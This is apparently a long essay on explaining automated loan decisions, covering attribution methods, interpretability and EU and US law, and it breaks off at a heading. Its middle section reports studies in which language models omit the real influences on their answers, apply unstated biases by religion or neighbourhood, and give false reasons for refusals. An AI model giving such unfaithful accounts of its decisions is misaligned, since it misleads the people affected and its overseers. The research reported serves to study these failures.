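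Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change. The lender's counterfactual works well for contesting. If the lender writes "with a debt of 10,900 instead of 12,000, we would have approved you", and the applicant actually owes 9,000, she will notice the clerk's mistake. A cryptographic proof that the lender followed its formula would not have revealed it. The counterfactual is good advice only until the lender retrains its model. Wachter and colleagues also acknowledge that it describes the model and not the world. Taking a second job for 3,000 a year might therefore get her the loan without making her more likely to repay it.

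Wachter and colleagues say that a counterfactual should ideally change as little as possible, but which change is smallest depends on how it is measured. In money, 1,090 of debt is a smaller change than 3,000 of income. But if debts typically differ from the median by 4,000 and incomes by 15,000, the change in debt is more than a quarter of the usual spread and the change in income only a fifth. They therefore suggest that several counterfactuals may help more than the single closest one, especially if the applicant can't change some of the facts, such as her credit history, which she can do nothing about except wait.

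### Approximating a model nobody can read

If the lender switches to a network, it can no longer multiply a weight by a difference to find how much each fact contributed, because the effect of one fact may depend on the others. Say a reference applicant scores 1.0. Changing only the debt to match the refused applicant's lowers the score to 0.8, changing only the history to match her short one lowers it to 0.6, and making both changes lowers it to −0.24. If the lender changes debt first, debt accounts for −0.2 and history for −1.04. If it changes history first, history accounts for −0.4 and debt for −0.84.

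SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, averages over all the orders. Here it gives debt −0.52 and history −0.72, which add up to the full drop of 1.24. These averages are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For n facts, the share of fact j is:

share of j = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other facts, and |S| is the number of facts in S. v(S) is the score when the model gets her values for the facts in S and replacement values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before j. With 20 facts there are over a million combinations, so software usually estimates the result from a sample of them.

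If SHAP draws replacement values from other people's records one fact at a time, it may combine one person's credit card balance with another's credit limit and a third person's share of the limit in use. No real applicant could have that record, but the explanation depends on how the network scores it. The alternative is to draw replacements only from people who resemble her in the remaining facts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that this generally gives different Shapley values unless the facts are independent of one another.

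LIME, the other common method, makes many slightly altered copies of her application and has the network score them. It then fits a simple weighted formula to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original, and presents the formula's weights as the explanation. Someone has to decide how similar a copy must be to count as close, and because the copies are random, running LIME again can give a different explanation.

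LIME and SHAP can both be correct and still rank the factors differently, even for the lender's original formula. A basic version of LIME would recover the formula's weights, 0.35 per year of history, 0.22 per thousand of debt and 0.08 per thousand of income, and so would rank credit history first for every applicant. SHAP, with the second person in the table as its reference, would rank this applicant's income first.

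For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction in their work. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal and another in which it counted against refusal. The team also compared six explanation methods on four datasets, including the records of 1,000 German loan applicants. The methods often disagreed about which facts mattered, in what order, or in which direction, though SHAP and LIME agreed closely on images. When data scientists were shown conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86 per cent of responses they either applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

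Newer research has found the same problem in credit models. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a combination of five models on public loan data. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important facts, but the similarity between their rankings could be due to chance. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), grouping exact ages into bands changed the predicted class in at most 5.8 per cent of cases. Yet in 45 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the test, the SHAP attribution changed a lot while the prediction stayed the same. LIME's attributions changed less than SHAP's but were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when the researchers repeated the same calculation.

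Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two explanations is correct often makes no sense until somebody states what each was supposed to measure. They want anyone who reports an attribution to also report its assumptions and what it was meant to measure, which would help an auditor. The applicant would benefit more if the lender fixed its method and reference group before any applications came in, because the lender couldn't then pick whichever reason was most convenient in her case.

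### Asking a language model for its reasons

A lender can ask a language model to explain its decision in plain English, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Neither necessarily avoids the problems above, because either can give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the answer. So it matters how faithful an explanation is, meaning how closely it matches what actually produced the output.

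Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's account of its answer is faithful. In the version that *CRoS* (2026) describes, they choose questions that a model answers correctly, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and select the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful account should mention it.

A model's own account of a decision often leaves out something that influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time. The paper also examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 per cent of them, the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its final answer, and in 11.8 per cent it appeared in neither. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the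 open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. A loan applicant would normally see only the answer, so the better account of why she was refused might be in the lender's log.

These percentages are rough. *Lie to Me* graded its models' reasoning with two automated methods, which rated 69.7 and 82.6 per cent of it faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such tests don't suit language models, because a model can answer the same question differently on another run, and asking it for an explanation can change the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model probably doesn't need several paragraphs of reasoning to turn down a loan, so I expect its reasons there to be less reliable than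 its working on a hard mathematics problem.

Similar omissions turn up in loan decisions, a less artificial setting than hints. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models decide 2,500 invented loan applications. They changed one detail at a time and recorded whether the decision flipped and whether the model cited that detail as a reason. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, usually without saying so. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision had flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

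Those effects are small, and Arcuschin and colleagues admit that some of the edits may have changed more than the intended detail. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, found much larger effects in four small open models. They presented each of 8,373 real American mortgage applications twice, once with its actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to minorities, and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same. Three of the models refused the version with the actual neighbourhood significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 per cent of applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods, but 34.0 per cent of the same applications when the neighbourhood was changed to a mostly white one.

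This experiment comes close to the case in the section's title. The models' weights are public, the prompts are printed in full, and the models ran without random sampling, so anyone with the same software and hardware should be able to reproduce the decisions. The models also gave reasons for each refusal, chosen from the nine standard codes that American mortgage lenders use. None of the codes covers the neighbourhood, so a model that refused someone because of it could at best have chosen "other". The models could also choose "credit history", although they had no information about the applicant's. Agarwal and colleagues discovered the neighbourhood's influence only by changing it and running the models again. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood didn't reliably reduce its influence.

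Sometimes the stated reason is false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, prompted small models to choose among candidate answers and identify what was missing from one they had ruled out. In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the text the model had just been given. A refused applicant could at least rebut a reason like that by pointing to the text.

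To be safer, a lender might calculate attributions first and use a language model only to write them up. Pratama and Tseng tried this with a small model, and in the case they examined, it wrote that three of the four factors raised the risk when the attributions showed they lowered it. One case with an old, small model doesn't show how often this happens. The lender could guard against it fairly easily by having a program compare each sentence with the figures before the letter goes out.

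### The case for self-explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think that tests built to catch failures miss what explanations are good for. If an explanation is faithful, it should help somebody predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to judge such things as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each answer. Other language models then predicted the first model's answer for a person who differed in at most two facts, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

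gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the gain is 30 per cent (0.06 / 0.20). Measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even when the other models were stronger, so a model's explanations seem to contain some information about how it decides.

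That average is better than the hint tests would suggest, but depending on the model, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should swerve. It let the car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, giving a preference for not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An applicant sees only one explanation and can't tell whether it is misleading.

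Models are worse at identifying what would have changed their decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to alter the facts of a case until their own prediction changed. The alterations nearly always worked but were far larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than 1.5 million dollars, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet and five bedrooms, 46 per cent of the time. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually gave one that was too small. On a task about people's incomes, this request reduced the share of alterations that worked from 97 to 36 per cent.

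For the lender, that could mean telling the applicant to pay off all 12,000 of her debt when 1,090 would be enough, or to pay off only 500, after which the model would refuse her again. The lender can avoid both mistakes by searching for the counterfactual, rerunning the stored model with lower and lower debts until the decision changes. A program can do this in a few seconds.

### Reading the network directly

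Researchers can also check a model's account of itself by looking at what happens inside the network. For a single decision, the most detailed method is circuit tracing. Researchers build a partial copy of the model, replacing the parts that are hardest to read with features, which are components that each respond to something more recognisable. They can then draw a graph for a particular prompt that runs from its words through the active features to the model's possible next words. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains that the weight of each arrow is how active a feature was, multiplied by how strongly it influences the next one. The paper uses these graphs to find individual sentences in a model's reasoning that don't match what the model was computing.

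When the lender's language model counts the monthly payment from the applicant's sister as a gift, such a graph might show which words on the bank statement led it to do so. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the copy only approximates the original, so the graph may cover just part of what the model did. The graphs are also too large to read until somebody prunes them or groups their parts, which requires judging what to leave out.

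Other tools describe a network's internal state in words. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three of them help to predict a model's behaviour. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. None of the three tools made the agent's estimates more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions nearly always mentioned both the relevant idea and the behaviour, but hardly ever said that one caused the other. The tools had done well in earlier tests on models deliberately trained to hide something, and the study did not test methods that alter a network's internal state. The result therefore doesn't rule out learning more from a network's internals, but these tools don't yet add much when predicting ordinary behaviour.

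Changing the input and running the model again worked much better. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed what a short piece of code with the misleading names "max" and "min" does in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts. A full investigation like this costs one or two dollars. The lender could likewise delete the sister's payment from the statement, or relabel it as wages, and check how the income estimate changes. It can do this only if it has kept the statement and can still run the same model, so good records make an explanation possible but don't provide one.

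### Whether to use opaque models at all

Most of these difficulties arise because somebody has to explain a model that people can't read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should design models for important decisions to be interpretable from the start. An explanation like LIME's is a simpler stand-in for the real model. If the stand-in agrees with the model on nine applicants in ten, the tenth gets a wrong explanation and has no way of knowing it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, doubts that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box and complains that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

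People usually defend complex models as more accurate, and according to Pratama and Tseng, lenders are unwilling to give up that advantage. But their own results show that extra complexity can help very little. Their combination of five models caught only six more of 1,422 defaults than a random forest did. A random forest is also hard to read, so this doesn't prove that a simple formula would have done as well.

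I think Rudin is mostly right about tables of figures like the lender's, where trying a simple model first takes little effort. Her advice is harder to follow for text and images, because no formula with four numbers can read a bank statement. The lender can still limit how much of the decision is opaque by using the language model only to estimate the applicant's income and letting the formula decide. The applicant can then check that single figure against her payslips.

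The philosopher Alex John London took nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still can't fully explain lithium. They were justified in using these drugs because they had evidence that the drugs helped. London argues that trust in medical AI can be justified in the same way, through careful tests of its accuracy. The Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening is a good example of such a test.

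His argument works less well for lending. The lender can't produce evidence as good as the Swedish trial's, because it doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can also profit from a rule that treats some good borrowers badly, whereas a doctor and her patient want the same thing. And testing the rule's accuracy wouldn't reveal that a clerk typed 12 instead of 9 for this applicant.

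John Zerilli and colleagues asked in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) whether people hold machines to a double standard. When a loan officer rejects an applicant, we accept an everyday reason such as "she owed too much" without examining his brain, even though he may not know what really swayed him. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that automated decisions should come with the same kind of reason, not an account of the machine's inner workings. The Center for Data Innovation went further, using a similar comparison to argue against requiring explanations at all.

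There is some evidence for doubting the reasons lenders give. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of American mortgage records from 2018 to 2021, in which lenders gave applicants of colour the unspecified reason "other" more often than comparable white applicants. The best reply to Zerilli and colleagues is that a biased model can affect every applicant at every branch on the same day, not just those a single loan officer sees. That justifies testing the model more rigorously than the officer, but it doesn't obviously entitle the applicant to a different kind of reason. She might reasonably expect a better-checked reason, though, because a model can be rerun with a different neighbourhood or a smaller debt.

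Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), raise an objection that applies even to Rudin's interpretable models. People may be unable to understand a rule, or they may understand it and still not see why anyone should use it. The lender's applicant can follow every step of the formula, but it doesn't show why a year of credit history is worth 0.35 points, or why it should count at all. If she asks, the lender can only point to its data. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document why they built a model as they did, so that others can judge whether those choices were sound.

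A rule that makes no intuitive sense can still be justified if it predicts well, and people often find bad rules intuitive. But somebody has to show that the rule predicts well, and for whom. The lender's 0.35 comes from 6,000 borrowers whom its staff had chosen to approve. If the other 4,000 would have given a different figure, the lender can tell the applicant exactly how her short history counted against her and still have had no good reason to refuse her.

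## Does the law demand records or reasons?

The refused applicant may not know how the lender built its model or why it refused her. Lawmakers have mostly treated these as separate problems. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes companies keep records about their AI systems and show most of those records to authorities and business customers. The applicant gets her reasons mainly from other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, and credit law from the 1970s in the United States. In December 2026 she can demand reasons in both places, but most of the AI Act's record-keeping duties for a system like the lender's don't apply until December 2027.

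### The file on the system

The Act describes transparency in recital 27, which is part of its preamble and doesn't bind anyone by itself. According to the recital, which *Transparency Obligations* quotes, companies should develop and use AI in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability". People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, deployers should know what it can and can't do, and affected people should know their rights. The recital closely follows the expert group's 2019 guidelines. It doesn't mention information asymmetry or reproduction, or specify who should get an explanation.

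The Act's binding duties on records apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, which Annex III says include those used to score people's creditworthiness. The lender built its own model and uses it, so it would have the duties of both provider and deployer. These duties would apply to a neural network, but the lender's four-number formula might be exempt because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines leave some uses of linear and logistic regression outside the definition of AI.

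Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider has to know where the data came from and why they were originally collected, examine them for bias, and identify gaps that could prevent compliance. In doing this, the lender would almost certainly notice that its records leave out the 4,000 people its staff refused. The duty goes beyond disclosure, because the lender has to look for problems that its staff may not know about yet.

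Some of those checks, such as comparing error rates by ethnicity or religion, need sensitive data that the GDPR normally bars the lender from using. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the Act, allows providers and deployers to use such data to find and correct bias if no other data will do and they delete the data afterwards. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias anyway, but the new article explicitly creates no such duty for deployers or for AI systems that aren't high-risk.

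Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents. They include:

- the system's general logic, what it optimises for, and the reasons for the main design choices
- where relevant, datasheets on the training data, covering their origin, selection, labelling and cleaning
- how the provider tested the system, with dated and signed reports
- how accurate the system is for particular groups of people
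- how people can oversee the system
- what the provider changed over the system's lifetime

Datasheets, which researchers proposed as a voluntary practice in 2018, thus become part of a legal file that the provider must keep for ten years. The lender would also have to write down why it built the model as it did, which is roughly what Selbst and Barocas wanted. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger ones.

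Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically while it runs. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, and financial firms keep them under their sector's record-keeping rules. But the Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For a credit model, it requires a level of traceability appropriate to the model's purpose. A log with only the date, score and result might satisfy a lenient inspector, but nobody could rerun the decision from it.

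Finally, Article 13 requires instructions for deployers. *Recital 72*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says these should help a deployer understand how the system works and its strengths and limitations. If the lender had bought its scoring model, the instructions would have to state how accurate it was and, where applicable, how to explain its output. Without this information, the lender might have to give the applicant an explanation that only its supplier could provide.

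### Who may read the file

The Act gives different people access to different records:

| Record | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, training data and test data | Market surveillance authorities |
| Source code | The same authorities, if documents and tests prove insufficient |
| Logs | Provider and deployer, and authorities on request |
| Instructions for use | Deployers and, for most uses in Annex III, the public through an EU database |
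| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information about a general-purpose model for companies that build on it | Those companies |
| Summary of a general-purpose model's training data | Everyone |

Market surveillance authorities are national bodies that police products already on sale. For banks and similar lenders, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. As Söderlund points out, these authorities can also demand technical information and make unannounced inspections, but Article 78 requires them to protect trade secrets and source code. Bodies that enforce equality law can see the documentation too. Since the 2026 amendments, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the company if necessary. Equality bodies can still ask the company directly where other laws give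 them that power.

The applicant sees very little of this. The lender must tell her that it used a high-risk system, and she can look up the system's entry in the EU database. The entry should briefly describe what information the system uses and how it works, so she might learn that her debt counts, but probably not how much. If the file contains a serious flaw, she depends on an authority to read it.

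### The language model the lender bought

Developers of general-purpose models, the Act's term for foundation models such as large language models, have had separate duties since August 2025. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model and to tell companies that build on it enough to understand its abilities and limits. This information should include the type and origin of the training data. The lender, which uses a bought-in model to estimate income from bank statements, could therefore ask for some of the information that most developers in the 2025 transparency index did not disclose. Developers of open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic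 risk.

Every developer, open-source or not, must publish a summary of its training data. Under the Commission's template, the summary must name large public datasets and the top 10 per cent of web domains by how much content the developer took from them. A newspaper could probably find its site on that list, but the owner of a small blog probably couldn't. The developer doesn't have to list individual works.

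California's training data law, Assembly Bill 2013, also requires a public summary, but only a "high-level" one. The law applies to generative AI systems, and the summary must give the sources or owners of the datasets and state whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information. Orr's complaint about OpenAI's summary shows how little a developer may think the law requires. Neither the European nor the Californian summary would show the applicant why the model classified a payment from her sister as a gift.

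### Reasons under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can give her side, contest the result, and demand that a person look at her case.

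To use those rights, she needs to know something about the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this included an explanation of the decision about her, because only the preamble mentions one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to one.

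It was also unclear who owed the information when one company calculated a score and another made the decision. In 2023, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled on this in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that a score is itself an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. Otherwise, a bank could say it had only followed the score, while the agency could say it had not made a decision.

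### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it didn't have to tell her more. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court found that this information didn't enable her to understand her score, and that D&B had broken the law.

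D&B still gave her nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, on the ground that D&B had already done enough. She went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought D&B should disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
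- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to disclose the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information. She had reason to check it, because the information D&B had given her showed very good credit standing, yet in the profile it had actually used, D&B rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

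The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires, and the CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. It held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. The CJEU reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest decisions, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for them.

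The CJEU then held that a company can't comply by sending only "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Nor can a company use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, although Wachter and Mittelstadt had both denied that the right existed.

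CK's own data came under a different part of Article 15, which lets people see the data a company holds about them and check that it is correct. D&B also had to explain why its actual profile of CK differed from the favourable one it had described to her.

Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about others, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU ruled this law incompatible with the GDPR because a country can't decide the outcome of such cases in advance.

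The judgment leaves CK dependent on others to verify what D&B tells her. She can check her own data but has no automatic right to the other people's scores that the expert wanted for comparison, though a court could examine them for her.

### The letter the lender should send

Under this judgment, the lender couldn't simply send the applicant its formula and leave her to work out the rest. The CJEU spoke of a complex formula, and one with four numbers is hardly that, but many applicants would still not know what to do with it. The lender could write something like this:

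"Our system refused your application automatically, based on your income of 30,000, your debt of 12,000 and your two years of credit history. A higher income and a longer credit history help, and debt counts against you. We would have approved you with a debt of 10,900 or an income of 33,000."

This would probably be enough, although a national court would have to decide. It would also let the applicant notice that she owes only 9,000. If the letter left out the figures, she could still find the clerk's mistake by asking for her data.

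A lender that used a neural network could still supply the counterfactual part of the explanation by rerunning its stored model, even if neither it nor the applicant understands how the network works. A LIME-style explanation is legally riskier, because wherever LIME's simpler formula disagrees with the network, the lender hasn't explained the procedure it actually applied. A chatbot's plausible account of its own decision has the same weakness.

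The lender might call its formula a trade secret, and a court could let it withhold the four numbers while ordering it to send the rest of the letter. But EU law protects information only if it isn't readily accessible to people in the trade, and Söderlund notes that the law permits reverse engineering. If the lender's website gives an answer for any figures people enter, a competitor could work out the formula from three thresholds, which would leave the lender little secrecy to protect.

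None of this obliges the lender to justify the formula, or to mention the 4,000 people missing from its data.

### What American lenders must say

In the United States, a lender has to give reasons for refusing credit even if no computer was involved. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the lender to notify the applicant of a refusal, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must state the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough. The rules make no exception for models that are hard to explain.

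The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender that uses a scoring system can choose which reasons to give. The lender can compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the threshold, or with everyone who applied, and name the factors on which she falls furthest below that group's average. It can also use another method that gives substantially similar results. The main reason given to the invented lender's applicant changes with the comparison. It might be her debt alone if she is compared with people who just passed, or her short credit history if she is compared with everyone who applied. Because the lender may use either comparison, it can choose whether to mention credit history at all.

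The American notice also reveals less than the European letter. Under the commentary, a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so the notice may name her debt without giving the figure. She might accept that reason as true and never learn that the lender recorded the debt as 12,000. If the lender used a credit bureau's report, another federal law entitles her to a free copy, but the bureau had the correct figure of 9,000 and the mistake is in the lender's own records.

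On the other hand, the American duty also applies when a loan officer makes the decision. The GDPR's right is certain to apply only if the decision was fully automated or someone drew strongly on an automated score, so an officer who really weighs the score against other facts could put the case outside that right. Regulation B also requires lenders to keep consumer applications and the information used to evaluate them for 25 months, much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

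### What applies in December 2026

Article 86 of the AI Act could fill the GDPR's gap. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that based a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A loan officer's involvement doesn't remove the right. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a loan applicant who was refused automatically would rely on the GDPR.

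Opinions differ on how much Article 86 adds. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, insists that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An opinion article for AlgoSoc predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect, because the GDPR already provides similar rights and the article covers only high-risk systems. For lending, that prediction seems right as long as lenders automate their refusals. Article 86 would matter more in hiring or university admissions, where people often make the final decision after seeing a score.

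People may not be able to use Article 86 yet, because the EU postponed much of the Act in the summer of 2026. Accounts of the postponement give different dates because lawmaking has several steps. According to the Council of the European Union (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

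The main duties on high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council said they changed the dates because standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has recognised, is presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. Only one harmonised standard had come out by October 2026. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether such standards were ready, but the final deadlines apply either way, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

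Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time. People who think the demands are reasonable can also object to the delay, because for another year the law won't require the lender to look for gaps in its data.

The wait could be much longer for a high-risk system that a company puts into use before the deadline, because the Act applies to it only once the company significantly changes its design. A lender that introduces a model on 1 December 2027 could therefore use it for years without an Annex IV file. Retraining the formula on newer records might not count as a significant change, though replacing it with a neural network surely would. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

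The postponement moves only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is postponed. The applicant could argue that Annex III already lists credit scoring by name. The lender could reply that no system in Annex III is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that even then its existing model falls under the exception for older systems. Both readings are possible, so the applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

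Her rights under the GDPR don't depend on any of these dates. Apart from the rules on using sensitive data, the 2026 regulation leaves the GDPR as it was. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a separate bill, so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal concerned when a lender may automate a refusal, not what it has to explain afterwards.

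## Does disclosure leave people better informed?

Laws that entitle the applicant to a letter, or an authority to a file, are based on the same assumption as the expert group's 2018 definition, that other people know more once the lender discloses something. That assumption can be wrong, because companies may disclose only what suits them, or because people may receive accurate information without judging a decision any better.

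### Why silence should give a seller away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers of good products would disclose their quality even if no law required it. Unlike Akerlof's car owners, who couldn't prove that their cars were good, the sellers they considered can prove quality at no cost. These sellers may stay silent but can't lie.

Suppose five companies sell credit models with error rates of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 per cent, and a bank pays more for a lower rate. If nobody publishes, the bank assumes the average, 15 per cent, so the companies at 5 and 10 per cent publish to get a better price. The three silent companies now average 20 per cent, which gives the one at 15 a reason to publish. The last two average 22.5, so the one at 20 publishes too. Only the worst company stays silent, and the bank can infer that its rate is 25 per cent. Economists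 call this unravelling.

If AI companies behaved like this, they would hardly have averaged 41 out of 100 on the 2025 transparency index. One reason they don't is that disclosure has downsides for a company. Suppose these hurt each company as much as six extra points of error would. The company at 5 per cent still publishes, and then so does the one at 10, because the silent companies average 17.5. But the company at 15 would gain only five points over the new average of 20, so it stays silent along with the two worst, and the bank can no longer tell the three apart.

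AI disclosures can be very hard to verify and risky for the developer. A customer can't confirm an error rate without suitable test cases or an auditor, and a detailed account of training may help rivals or people who want to sue. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a developer that lists its sources makes further claims easier to draft. Wan and colleagues suspect that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one, and they don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the weakest topics. Direct requests did have some effect, with companies in 2024 making new information public for an average of 16.6 of the index's 100 indicators.

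Unravelling also requires buyers who treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information before a receiver acted. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted this accurately on average, and withheld more when they expected receivers to be less suspicious.

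If the bank goes on assuming 15 per cent for every silent company, the companies at 20 and 25 do better by saying nothing. A VoxEU column concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". That is harder with AI, because a silent company may never have measured its error rate. It may even prefer not to measure it, since it can't be blamed for hiding a figure it doesn't have. A lender also has less reason to be open with an applicant it refuses, because she can't reward it by taking out a loan.

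### A simple model in plain sight

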